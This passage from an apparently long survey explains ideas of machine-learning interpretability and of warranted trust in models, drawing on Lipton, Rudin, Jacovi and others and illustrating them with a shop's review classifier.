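The last aim, fair and ethical decisions, arises because accuracy does not show whether a model discriminates. Courts already used algorithms to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Lipton argued that people can contest such a decision only if the explanation gives clear reasons that they could prove false and there is a way to change the decision when they do. He found that published work on interpretability barely addressed this.

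### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton divides the proposed ways of making models interpretable into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which extracts further information from a trained model.

Transparency can apply to the whole model, its parts or the way it learns. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. This is stricter than being able to guess the output. Simulatability can be judged by the size of the model or by the amount of computation needed for one prediction. These can differ, since a decision tree may have thousands of branches while any single prediction follows only one short path.

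A model is *decomposable* if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A branch of a decision tree might stand for "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warns that the weights of a linear model can seem more meaningful than they are, because each weight depends on which other features the model includes. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the features include old age and infancy.

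The same thing can happen with words. In an invented set of reviews, 40% of those containing neither "support" nor "nobody" are negative, as are 20% of those with only "support" and 90% of those with both. "Nobody" never appears without "support", and 80% of reviews with "support" also contain "nobody". A linear model that uses both words to predict negative reviews gives "support" a weight of −0.2 and "nobody" a weight of +0.7. A model that uses only "support" gives it a weight of +0.36, because 76% of reviews with "support" are negative. Both weights for "support" are correct for their models, but neither is simply the effect of the word.

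*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For linear models, researchers can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data they have not seen. They have no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

Post-hoc explanations take several forms:

- **Text.** A second model can learn to put reasons into words. In one project Lipton cites, it learned from explanations that human players had given for their moves in a game, so its explanations could be plausible without describing how the first model chose its actions.
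- **Visualisation.** Researchers can draw a map in which examples that the model represents similarly lie close together, or alter a picture to excite one part of a network and see what emerges. One network, probably because its training set contained so many animals, produced dogs' faces everywhere.
- **Local explanations.** These describe the model's behaviour around one input, as LIME does. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect the output, can change a great deal when a single pixel changes.
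- **Examples.** The model can point to the training cases that it represents most similarly, much as doctors justify a treatment by citing case studies.

People lack every kind of transparency that Lipton lists. They give reasons for their decisions, but the process that produces the reasons may be separate from the one that produced the decision. So anyone who calls human decisions interpretable must mean it in the post-hoc sense.

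### Two classifiers compared

Suppose the shop can choose between two classifiers for its reviews. One is a linear model with a constant and a weight for each of 50,000 words. It adds the constant to the weights of the words in a review and converts the total into a probability. The other is a small neural network that checks for only 20 words, such as "refund" and "great". Each of its three hidden units computes a weighted sum of those words and passes it through a curved function, and the network combines the three results into a probability. It has 67 parameters: 60 weights and three constants for the hidden units, and three weights and one constant for the output.

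| Meaning of "interpretable" | Linear model | Small network | More interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person can take in the whole model | 50,001 numbers | 67 numbers | Network |
| A person can calculate one prediction | Add 14 weights and a constant for the battery review | Three sums, three curved functions, one final sum | Linear model, slightly |
| Every part has an intuitive meaning | One weight per word | Each hidden unit mixes 20 words | Linear model |
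| Training has a predictable result | One solution, with standard methods | Depends on the random starting point | Linear model |
| The model can find similar examples | It learns no representation beyond word weights | It represents each review by three learned numbers | Network, possibly |

Reading all of the linear model's weights at one per second would take almost 14 hours, but for a single review the manager needs only the weights of the words in it. So even ranking models by how "simulatable" they are gives two different results, one for the whole model and one for a single prediction.

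The comparison is uneven, since a network that uses only 20 words would probably be less accurate. A linear model restricted to the same 20 words would have 21 numbers and would do better than the network on every row except perhaps the last. Linear models are therefore easier to understand than networks of equal size, but in practice the models people compare are seldom the same size. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) had already questioned whether large, real-world linear classifiers are more interpretable than neural networks.

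Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks. He adds that they often need heavily processed features to match a network's accuracy, and that their inputs are then no longer meaningful. He also concludes that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in which sense and, for a post-hoc method, show that the method achieves a stated goal.

Lipton's other two conclusions are warnings. The first is that insisting on transparency can conflict with what people want AI to do. For example, a hospital might win doctors' trust with a simple model but give patients worse care than an opaque model would have allowed. The second is that post-hoc explanations can mislead, especially when developers tune them to satisfy people, because a developer may unintentionally produce something plausible but false. Lipton compares such explanations to those in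 university admissions, where officials have used words like "leadership" and "originality" to disguise racial or gender discrimination.

His categories make it harder to use the word "interpretable" vaguely, but the shop's manager can't learn from them which kind of interpretability she needs or how to measure whether she has it.

### When people need it, and how to test for it

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. They argue that people need it when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain an estimate of a missile's position is, for example, but they can't calculate the harm from a requirement they forgot to state.

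They give five situations in which this happens. Scientists want knowledge but can't fully state what it is. Engineers can't list every way a complex system might fail. A lender may want to be fair without being able to define fairness. A medical system may aim to lower cholesterol while ignoring whether patients will take the pills. Finally, two clear goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may conflict in ways nobody fully understands.

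Some systems need no explanation, either because their mistakes have no serious consequences or because long use has validated them well enough. Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples include systems that place advertisements, sort post and prevent aircraft collisions. So even these advocates of interpretability accept that people can justifiably trust a system without an explanation.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan went further in *Against Interpretability*, arguing that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination, and that they can often reach those goals in other ways. To find out whether a lender's model treats women worse, for example, an auditor can compare its decisions on similar applications from men and women without knowing how it calculates them. Grote took a similar approach to medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity*,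 arguing that opacity matters insofar as it may stop a model from working in new settings or make doctors' decisions with it worse. He therefore weighed explainable AI against relying on evidence that a model is reliable and against building models that are interpretable by design.

Krishnan's argument is strong against people who treat interpretability as valuable in itself, but weaker where nobody knows what to audit. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that developers may overlook a bias until it turns up in the data, and an audit by sex will not find discrimination by postcode. Explanations might reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, as LIME did with "Posting". Whether they do so often enough to justify the effort of producing them is an empirical question.

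Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of testing:

| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People who would use the system | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with and without explanations |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simplified task | Volunteers use an explanation to predict the model's output |
| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A calculation | Researchers count the rules in a model |

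The first level gives the best evidence because it measures how well the system serves its purpose, but it is also the most expensive. As a baseline, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend measuring how much explanations written by people help. Counting rules, at the least expensive level, costs almost nothing but makes sense only if earlier experiments have shown that people better understand models with fewer rules. LIME's tests with simulated users also belong at this level.

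The simplified tasks also differ in what they measure. In one, participants see two explanations and choose the better one. This rewards plausibility, since they have no way of knowing which explanation is faithful. In others, participants predict the model's output or say what would have to change to get a different one, which tests what they have learned about the model.

These levels turn a vague claim into one that an experiment can refute. But researchers still have to find out which cheap tests predict success in real use, which Doshi-Velez and Kim listed as an open problem. They suggested a large table of how well each method performs on each real task, but admitted that every cell would require an expensive study.

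### Models that need no separate explanation

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that when a decision can seriously affect someone's life, developers should build a model that people can understand directly instead of explaining a black box. What counts as understandable depends on the field, so Rudin does not offer a single definition of such a model, but its form is usually constrained, for example by having few rules.

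Her main example is COMPAS, the commercial tool for predicting reoffending, which uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS produced a replacement with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

1. a man aged 18 to 20, or
2. aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
3. someone with more than three previous offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of both kinds of error. CORELS searches for the list of rules f that minimises

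(share of training cases that f gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in f)

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Simplicity also has practical benefits. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin also makes a general argument that post-hoc explanations must be wrong. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, people could use it in place of the black box. So the explanation must differ from the black box somewhere, and if it is wrong for one case in ten, nobody can tell whether to trust it in a given case. This argument is convincing for explanations that are models meant to imitate the black box, but it doesn't apply to every explanation, because a statement can be incomplete without being false. For example, "Deleting *died* lowers the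 probability from 0.94 to 0.60" is true, though it describes very little of what the shop's classifier does.

Rudin also argues that even a very good imitation may compute its outputs differently from the original model. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. That would not settle whether the scores are fair. She suggests "summaries of predictions" as a more accurate name for such imitations.

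She also calls it a myth that accuracy always requires giving up interpretability. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results led to larger gains because they helped the team correct the data. But most of her evidence comes from data with meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. A review has no such columns until somebody creates them, and no one has written a short list of rules that can do what a large language model does.

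Rudin proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal with the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions. Rudin's weaker proposal would require companies to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

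Rudin's position has since lost ground among researchers. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) attributes this to the lower performance of many interpretable models, and to Lipton's point that such models do not always give people the understanding they want. The three-rule list passes Lipton's strictest test, since anyone can work through it in seconds, but a list of 200 rules would not. Rudin would agree, since she criticises older methods for producing lists that long. Her case is strongest for small models of tabular data, and it leaves open what to do about language models.

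### Explanation as communication

Rudin distinguishes between interpretable models and explained ones, but other writers use the terms differently. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, follow a convention in which interpretability is a passive property of a model, while explainability involves actively explaining something to a user. Calderon and Reichart note that much of the NLP literature uses the two words interchangeably. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, uses both words to mean how well a person could understand a decision, and contrasts them with *explanation*, the act of telling someone the reasons for it.

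Miller was mainly concerned that researchers relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, although philosophers and psychologists had studied the subject for decades. After surveying more than 250 publications, he drew four lessons. People ask why one thing happened *instead of another*. They expect an explanation to select one or two causes from very many. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Explanations are also social, so a good explainer considers what the listener already believes.

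The shop's manager may ask why the battery review is negative. If she means "why not positive?", the dead battery is a good answer. If she means "why not mixed, given that the customer liked the sound?", she needs to know why the complaints outweighed the praise. A list of word scores for "negative" is the same for both questions. Telling her that 96% of reviews containing "died" are negative would not satisfy her unless she also learned why the word matters to the classifier.

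Researchers still use this account. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) adopts it on the grounds that art historians arrive at meaning through dialogue. But Miller's evidence is about what people find satisfying, and he acknowledges that bias affects which causes people select. A developer who followed his advice closely could make an unfaithful explanation more convincing. His work is useful for presenting an explanation after someone has established that it is true of the model.

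Calderon and Reichart follow the same division when they distinguish extracting an insight from communicating it. They count any approach that extracts insights into a "mechanism" of the system as an interpretability method. A mechanism can be the route from input to output or the work of a single internal component. This definition is broad enough to include sets of test questions that probe a model's behaviour, and a regulator's check that a model performs equally well for two groups, which Lipton would have called a metric. The distinction makes clear that explanations have an audience, but the broad definition blurs the line between interpreting a model and testing it.

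Researchers use the older terms inconsistently. Lipton lists written explanations as post-hoc, while Calderon and Reichart classify natural-language explanations, including chains of thought, as intrinsic. "Intrinsic" here concerns when an explanation arises, so it does not imply that the text is faithful.

### "Mechanistic" interpretability

Since 2020 another term has become popular for research on the insides of neural networks. Saphra and Wiegreffe found four uses of "mechanistic interpretability":

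- In its narrow technical sense, it means finding the causal steps inside a network that lead from input to output.
- In its broad technical sense, it covers any study of a model's internals, even one that finds only correlations.
- In its narrow cultural sense, it means work by a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject through concerns about AI safety.
- In its broad cultural sense, it means all interpretability research on AI, and on language models especially.

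One example of the narrow technical sense is an explanation of how a language model reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Some attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text, locate an earlier "A", and others copy the letter that followed it. Researchers call this combination an induction head. Some researchers now apply a stricter standard and consider this explanation incomplete, because it doesn't explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern or turns the copied letter into a prediction.

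Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work on image classifiers from saliency maps, which were drawing growing criticism. The approach was new in computer vision, but NLP researchers had already been studying neurons, attention and internal representations for years when Olah's group and others turned to language models in 2021. The newcomers published mostly on blogs and forums, and established NLP researchers complained that they were rediscovering known results. Many NLP researchers later adopted the label, partly because students and funders liked it.

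By 2024 the label "mechanistic" often depended more on who wrote a paper than on its method. One popular guide counted the technique of activation patching as mechanistic, but not a well-known paper that used it. The word alone is therefore not evidence that researchers have found a cause. Mechanistic research also fits awkwardly into Lipton's scheme, because it examines a model after training, as post-hoc methods do, but tries to find out how the model works, which he calls transparency. Lipton had warned that his division was not absolute.

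### Interpretation as a kind of evaluation

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models if its claims meet scientific standards. Two models can have identical test scores while one reasons soundly and the other uses shortcuts, and only examining their internals would show the difference. Lipton had also argued that test scores leave something out, and he asked researchers to say what they mean by interpretability. Lee and colleagues ask that researchers' claims also be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

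Their example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English doesn't give the doctor's sex, but Spanish requires a choice, and the model chose the masculine form. Suppose researchers find a neuron that causes this choice, and that in the model's training data all the doctors were men and all the men were doctors. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest that the model infers sex from profession, or it might respond to men. The training data fits both explanations, but researchers can test them with a sentence about a male nurse, which should activate the neuron only if it responds to men.

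Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against these standards. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to name. Concept bottleneck models make predictions from concepts that experts specified. Attention methods examine which words a model attends to, and probing trains a simple classifier to detect information in a model's internal states.

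| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and five of the twelve are "maybe". None of the families meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fall short partly because their features depend on the text used to find them. In one case, researchers found a feature in chat conversations that was connected with refusing requests, but it did not carry over when the model read ordinary web text.

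The standards apply to claims about a model, not to anyone's understanding of it. A claim about a neuron could meet all three and still mean nothing to the shop's manager unless someone explained what it implies for her reviews.

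## What trust in a model means, and when an explanation justifies it

Lipton found that researchers used "trust" to mean several things, from confidence in a model's accuracy to a feeling of ease with it. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) proposed a single definition precise enough for experiments. Researchers can use it to ask when an explanation gives someone a good reason to trust a model, as well as whether it makes them trust it.

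### Trusting a model to keep a contract

The definition starts from a common account of trust between people in sociology, in which one person trusts another if she believes that he will act in her interest and accepts being vulnerable to what he does. A loan officer who relies on an AI system's credit scores is vulnerable in this way, because a score may be wrong and the applicant may then default. If she believed that the scores could not be wrong, or did not care about defaults, she might still use them, but she would not be trusting the system in this sense.

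People trust, on this account, so that they can anticipate what will happen when something is at risk. What a user anticipates is that the model will keep to some agreement, which Jacovi and colleagues call a contract. Nobody has to have written the contract down. It may be that the model labels reviews correctly, that it treats men and women alike, or that it keeps customers' names private. For a person H, a model M and a contract C, the definitions are:

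- M is *trustworthy* with respect to C if it is capable of keeping C.
- H *trusts* M with respect to C if H believes that M is trustworthy in this respect and accepts being vulnerable to what M does.
- H *distrusts* M with respect to C if H believes that M cannot keep C and therefore refuses to be vulnerable to it.

Someone who has never thought about a model neither trusts nor distrusts it. A person can also trust a model with one contract and distrust it with another. Jacovi and colleagues quote Robert Hoffman, who studies how people work with machines. He was sure that his word processor would handle simple documents and equally sure that it would crash on long ones.

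They insist that anyone writing about trust in a model should state the contract, because different contracts require different evidence. A list of influential words may help the shop's manager judge whether her classifier handles reviews sensibly, but it gives her no evidence about whether the company running the classifier stores her customers' data safely.

### Warranted trust and calibrated trust

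Jacovi and colleagues call a user's trust in a model warranted if the model's trustworthiness caused it. One can test this by changing the model's ability to keep the contract and seeing whether the user's trust changes too.

Suppose the manager trusts her classifier because its screen looks professional. Companies with large budgets tend to build both good screens and good classifiers. But if someone secretly damaged the classifier and left the screen alone, she would trust the classifier as much as before. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the classifier is excellent. Trusting an excellent classifier does her no harm, but when she buys another product, she may trust a bad classifier because its screen looks equally good.

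Distrust is warranted if it comes from the model's inability to keep the contract. Jacovi and colleagues treat this as a good outcome, since people can use an imperfect model if they know what it can't do. By this standard, LIME succeeded with the students who stopped trusting the wolf classifier after seeing that it detected snow.

Lee and See had earlier asked a slightly different question, whether trust matches the system's capability. They call this match *calibration*. They also define *resolution*, which is how much trust changes when capability changes, and *specificity*, which is how closely trust follows the capability of a particular part of the system or the system's capability in a particular situation. If a classifier's accuracy rises from 60% to 95% but a manager's trust in it rises only from 70 to 75 on a scale of 100, her trust has poor resolution. If she trusts it equally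 on all products although it fails on one, her trust has poor specificity.

Trust can be calibrated without being warranted. For example, a manager who gives a rating of 90 to any classifier with a good interface is perfectly calibrated when the classifier happens to be 90% accurate. Warranted trust can also be at the wrong level. *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) notes that when trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, a causal link between them does not justify any particular degree of trust. Someone's trust might rise and fall with the model's accuracy but always be 20 points too high.

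Lee and See's first piece of advice to designers was to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. They suggested that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better if people are more likely to trust it to the right extent. Researchers have adopted this aim, but Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) found in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* that the field still had no agreed definition of appropriate trust.

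### Trust from reasoning and trust from results

Jacovi and colleagues call trust *intrinsic* if it comes from the model's reasoning and *extrinsic* if it comes from the model's behaviour.

Intrinsic trust requires that the user understand how the model actually reasons and that this reasoning match what she thinks it should be. A doctor can earn this kind of trust by citing respectable studies. Her patient does not have to understand the studies, as long as he knows they are respectable and support what the doctor says.

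A convincing but unfaithful explanation fails the first condition, because the user has not understood the model's real reasoning. A small decision tree for a specialist task can fail the second. A layperson may be able to follow every branch without knowing which branches are sensible, and so gain no intrinsic trust in the tree. The user's expectations can be modest, though. It may be enough to know that a model should not judge a text by the number of commas in it.

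The second condition depends heavily on the user's judgement. When the model reasons as she would, that is evidence of trustworthiness only if her reasoning is good. A manager who thinks customers who write in capitals are never serious would be reassured to learn that her classifier ignores them. She might also reject a classifier that had found a real pattern she didn't know about.

Extrinsic trust is like trusting a doctor because she has a long record of correct diagnoses or a degree from a school with rigorous examinations. It requires both a trustworthy model and a trustworthy evaluation, which a model can pass only if it can keep the contract. The evidence may be an expert's opinion, results from real use, or results on a test set. Real use provides the most realistic cases, but nobody controls which ones occur. Developers can choose test cases to suit a contract, for instance to compare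 the model's performance on two large groups of people of different races.

An evaluation of this kind assumes that its data are accurate and representative, that conditions will not change much, and that a good score means the model can keep the contract. The last assumption is hard to defend for a contract like fairness, because fairness has several formal measures that no model can satisfy all at once.

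Jacovi and colleagues suggest that explanation may be uniquely suited to giving ordinary users intrinsic trust. If they are right, explanation is necessary only for intrinsic trust, not for other kinds.

### A classifier that is right half the time

A thought experiment in the same paper shows what a user can gain from knowing more than a model's accuracy. In this version, with invented numbers, the shop has 100 short reviews and 100 long ones, and a classifier labels each one positive or negative. It gets 90 of the short reviews right but only 10 of the long ones. Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than tossing a coin, and a manager who knew only that figure would get rid of it.

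But if she learns about the pattern, she can reverse the classifier's answers on long reviews. There are only two labels, so whenever the classifier is wrong, the opposite label is right.

| What the manager does | Short reviews right | Long reviews right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every label | 90 | 10 | 50% |
| Accepts labels on short reviews, tosses a coin on long ones | 90 | 50 (on average) | 70% |
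| Accepts labels on short reviews, reverses them on long ones | 90 | 90 | 90% |

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on whether the user has access to the patterns that distinguish its correct outputs from its mistakes, and not really on its overall performance. Older research on automation is consistent with this. Lee and See report that people will rely on a faulty system if they already know about the fault, and that a small fault with unpredictable results can damage trust more than a large but constant one.

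However, the manager could also discover this pattern without an explanation, by sorting the test results by length and counting the errors, which is a form of evaluation. Jacovi and colleagues note that well-calibrated probabilities can have the same effect as an explanation. If the classifier gave high probabilities only to labels that were likely to be right, the manager would know which labels to accept.

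An explanation could add the reason for the pattern, which matters when conditions change. Suppose the classifier uses only the first sentence, and long reviews usually open with the opposite of their verdict ("Beautiful headphones", followed by a page of complaints). The shop then asks customers to start with a one-line verdict. The classifier now gets 90% of long reviews right, so a manager who keeps reversing its answers gets only 10% right. She could have foreseen this if she had known the reason for the earlier errors, but with only the table of errors, she would have to find out from new mistakes.

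### The claim restated, and how to test it

Jacovi and colleagues say that explanations should make a model more trustworthy, increase trust in a trustworthy model, or increase distrust in an untrustworthy one. They propose this in place of the familiar claim that explanations increase trust. Each goal concerns a stated contract, and the resulting trust or distrust must be warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues argue that an explanation can make a model more trustworthy. Their example is the half-right classifier, whose explanation reveals a signal that the user can act on. Ferrario and Loi object that a user's ability to spot errors does not make the algorithm more accurate. They seem right, because the classifier's accuracy stayed at 50% while the combined accuracy of the manager and the classifier rose to 90%. If the contract required explainability, a model without explanations would be untrustworthy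 by definition, but Ferrario and Loi reply that this assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

To find out whether trust is warranted, Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment with three steps:

1. Measure how much people trust the model.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, by damaging it, improving it or replacing it with a perfect one.
3. Measure their trust again.

The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Suppose that researchers use this method to compare two kinds of explanation and get these average ratings, which are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100:

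| | Classifier 95% accurate | Same classifier, damaged to 70% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80 | 74 | −6 |
| Explanation A | 92 | 90 | −2 |
| Explanation B | 84 | 58 | −26 |

People who saw explanation A hardly noticed when the classifier got much worse, while people who saw B did notice. A would still have come out ahead in an experiment that used only the undamaged classifier, because it produced the most trust.

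To work well, the protocol also needs a control group that uses an unaltered model for the same length of time, because trust may drift as people get used to a model. Participants need a chance to discover the alteration for themselves, since otherwise the researchers would be measuring trust in their own announcement. The size of the change in trust does not show whether trust was at the right level, since a fall from 100 to 74 is as large as B's fall from 84 to 58.

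Jacovi and colleagues also object to experiments in which participants have nothing to lose. If someone can see the right answer at a glance and nothing bad happens when the model is wrong, asking whether she trusts the model measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. They judged that only two or three of the seven datasets in ERASER, a benchmark for explanations in NLP, involved enough effort and serious enough consequences. A suitable task would be reading a long clinical trial report to decide whether the treatment had an effect.

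This standard would disqualify many existing experiments as studies of trust. Researchers can partly meet it by paying participants for correct decisions, though losing a small bonus is a much milder risk than acting on a wrong diagnosis. Experiments without stakes can still test whether people can predict a model's outputs. Jacovi and colleagues consider this useful but insufficient, because people can't check some contracts, such as one about privacy, by looking at single outputs.

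### Distrust and appropriate reliance

People can make the mistake of rejecting a model's advice when it is right or accepting it when it is wrong. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* argues that researchers on explanation mostly worry about the first mistake, because they describe their aim as increasing trust. Lowering people's trust in general would not solve the second, since they would then reject more good advice too. They need reasons not to rely on the model in the cases where it is wrong.

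The survey therefore proposes treating trust and distrust as separate dimensions. Low trust is an absence of hope and confidence, while high distrust is active wariness. Someone can have high trust and high distrust at once, using a system for what it offers while watching for faults. The survey's example is "trust but verify". It acknowledges that few researchers have tested the separation empirically and that much of the case for it rests on common sense.

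Contracts can explain some of the same cases with a single dimension of trust. A manager who trusts the classifier on short reviews and distrusts it on long ones has two attitudes because she is thinking of two contracts. The idea of a separate wariness is still useful, because contracts do not explain why a manager would check the classifier's answer on the next short review when she believes it will probably be right.

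### Whether trust needs explanation at all

Shen accepts that trust concerns contracts but argues that all contracts are about behaviour. On this view an AI system is a tool that turns inputs into outputs, and with any random settings held fixed, it always gives the same output for the same input. Every contract then comes down to how well the model does some task on some data. Its trustworthiness is a probability:

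P(the model keeps the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

Shen ranks people's access to a model by level to work out what evidence they need. At level 0 they do not know the model exists. At level 1 they know about it but can run it only in a limited way. At level 2 they can run it whenever they like on any input, and at level 3 they can also understand its inner workings.

Shen's main argument is that someone with level 2 access can gather behavioural evidence about any contract, so level 2 is sufficient for evaluating trust and level 3 is not necessary. Shen then asks whether understanding a model would be enough for someone who could not run it. Programmers can trust a very short program after reading it, but they test longer ones. Doctors likewise want trials of a new drug, however good the theory of how it works. Nobody can determine what some programs will do without running them.

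Shen limits the claim that black-box access is *necessary* to "many real problems" and allows that reading a simple model may suffice. But even with a model as simple as Rudin's three-rule list for predicting arrests, reading the rules shows only what it will predict. Checking whether the predictions come true requires comparing them with records of what defendants did. The person who trusts the model need not make that comparison. A patient who has never run a medical model can still have warranted trust in it if competent experts have tested it.

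Testing and explaining are also less distinct than they appear on the ladder. LIME, for instance, needs only level 2 access, but Shen regards such methods as attempts to answer level 3 questions, and the attempts succeed only if the explanation is faithful.

Shen thinks explanations are good at revealing a model's limitations. If a model recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon beside it, one explanation that reveals this is enough to predict that the model will do badly on pictures without spoons. Even dozens of sensible-looking explanations, however, do not show that a model will work. So explanations are better at justifying distrust in a model than trust.

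### When tests differ from use

Even when people can run a model at will, what they learn is limited by the inputs they think to try. Shen mentions early medical models whose developers tested them on patients from one hospital and wrongly concluded that the models would work at another.

A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Let q be the share of inputs in real use that belong to kinds the tests left out. Then:

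error rate in use = (1 − q) · (error rate on tested kinds) + q · (error rate on untested kinds)

Suppose the shop's classifier gets 1% of reviews wrong when they are of the kinds in its test. Next year, 5% of reviews will be transcripts of spoken complaints, which the test did not include. The overall error rate could be anything from 0.95% to 5.95%, depending on how the classifier does on the transcripts. A larger test of the old kinds would measure the 1% more precisely but would barely narrow that range. The manager could test the classifier on transcripts, but only if somebody thinks of it in time. She also can't test every possible input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 6 × 10⁶⁵ different sequences of 14 words.

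A model might also respond to a difference between test inputs and live ones. Suppose the shop removes order numbers from archived reviews before testing its classifier on them, and the classifier has learned to label anything with an order number as positive. It could pass the test and then mislabel every live complaint. Since identical inputs produce identical outputs, the shop could catch this by testing on exact copies of live reviews. That is practical for a classifier, but much harder for a system that holds long conversations, where each input includes everything both sides have written so far.

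Studying the inside of the classifier might reveal the fault without a live review, but some explanations would not. LIME never adds words to a review, so its explanations of archived reviews would not show that order numbers matter.

Shen's argument therefore works well when tests resemble actual use. When they do not, black-box access is sufficient only in the sense that some input would reveal the problem, and the testers may never find it. Even then, an explanation is not strictly necessary. The shop could, for example, have its staff label live reviews for a month and compare their labels with the classifier's. An explanation is most valuable when such a trial would be too slow or too dangerous.

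### Trusting a doctor who uses a model

Ferrario and Loi reach a conclusion close to Shen's by a different argument. They understand trust as relying on something with little or no monitoring. On this view, explainability fosters trust only if it justifies the belief that a system is trustworthy and that belief leads people to monitor the system less.

They doubt that it does either for a doctor who uses medical AI. Tests can establish the system's reliability without explanations. And a doctor who studies the explanation of each output is monitoring the system, so by their definition she does not fully trust it. If an explanation leads her to stop checking, it has increased her trust without justifying it.

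One could object that doctors should trust a system more when developers have used explanations to find and fix its faults. Ferrario and Loi answer that tests of the repaired system will show how reliable it is, whether or not explanations helped with the repair. Like Shen's argument, this answer depends on how well the tests measure reliability.

They argue that explanation is more likely to support a patient's trust in the doctor and the AI system together. In their example, a dermatologist and an AI system disagree about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The system is more accurate on average than doctors with her experience, so she hesitates to overrule it. An explanation then shows that the system relied on parts of the picture far from the lesion, and she follows her own judgement. Patients therefore have reason to trust the use of AI partly because they can trust the doctor not to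 defer to it completely.

Whether doctors should use explanations to decide when to overrule a system depends on how well they use them. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases, each with two possible diagnoses. If explanations lead a doctor to correct six of the system's ten mistakes and wrongly overrule it twice, together they get 94 cases right. If she corrects three mistakes and wrongly overrules it seven times, they get 86, and her patients would have been better off if she had accepted every answer.

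## What researchers and practitioners say explanations are for

A doctor deciding whether to overrule a system needs explanations that help her find its mistakes, while the company selling it may prefer explanations that reassure her. Judging whether explanations work therefore requires knowing what people want from them. Researchers have studied this by reviewing thousands of papers and interviewing people who build AI systems, and a few have observed those people at work.

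### Four perspectives

Calderon and Reichart drew on earlier surveys to divide the need for interpretability into four perspectives:

| Perspective | Who wants it | What for | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Developers | Finding faults and building better models | Locating the neurons that store a fact in order to edit it |
| Business | Companies, customers and regulators | Informed decisions, legal compliance, customers' trust | Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad" tool |
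| Scientific | Researchers in many fields | Learning about people from their language | Identifying boredom as a risk factor for suicidal thoughts, using a model's representations of Facebook posts |
| Social | The public | Fairness, safety, public trust | Checking that a model does not reproduce prejudices in its training data |

Trust appears in two of these rows, with different aims. A business wants customers to trust its product. Under the social perspective, interpretability helps society decide whether to accept or reject a model, which is closer to warranted trust. The other two perspectives hardly involve trust. For example, a developer who finds the neurons behind a false statement can try to correct the error whatever users think of the model. So there can be good reasons to explain a model even if the argument from trust fails.

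### The methods that papers use

Calderon and Reichart also counted papers. They searched an academic database with phrases such as "LLM interpretability" and "user trust in NLP", and found 14,676 papers whose title or abstract contained suitable keywords. They then used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to label each paper's relevance, field, and kind of explanation from its title and abstract. They ran the model three times per paper and took the majority answer, which left 2,009 relevant papers from 2015 to 2024.

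One of the two researchers checked the language model's labels on 100 papers and agreed with over 90% of them for most properties, including 92% for the kind of explanation. Agreement was only 81% on whether an explanation concerned one prediction or the whole model. In most of those disagreements the model had answered "unknown", and agreement was 92% when such cases were excluded. Of the papers the model kept, 96% were relevant, but that figure doesn't measure how many relevant papers the model discarded.

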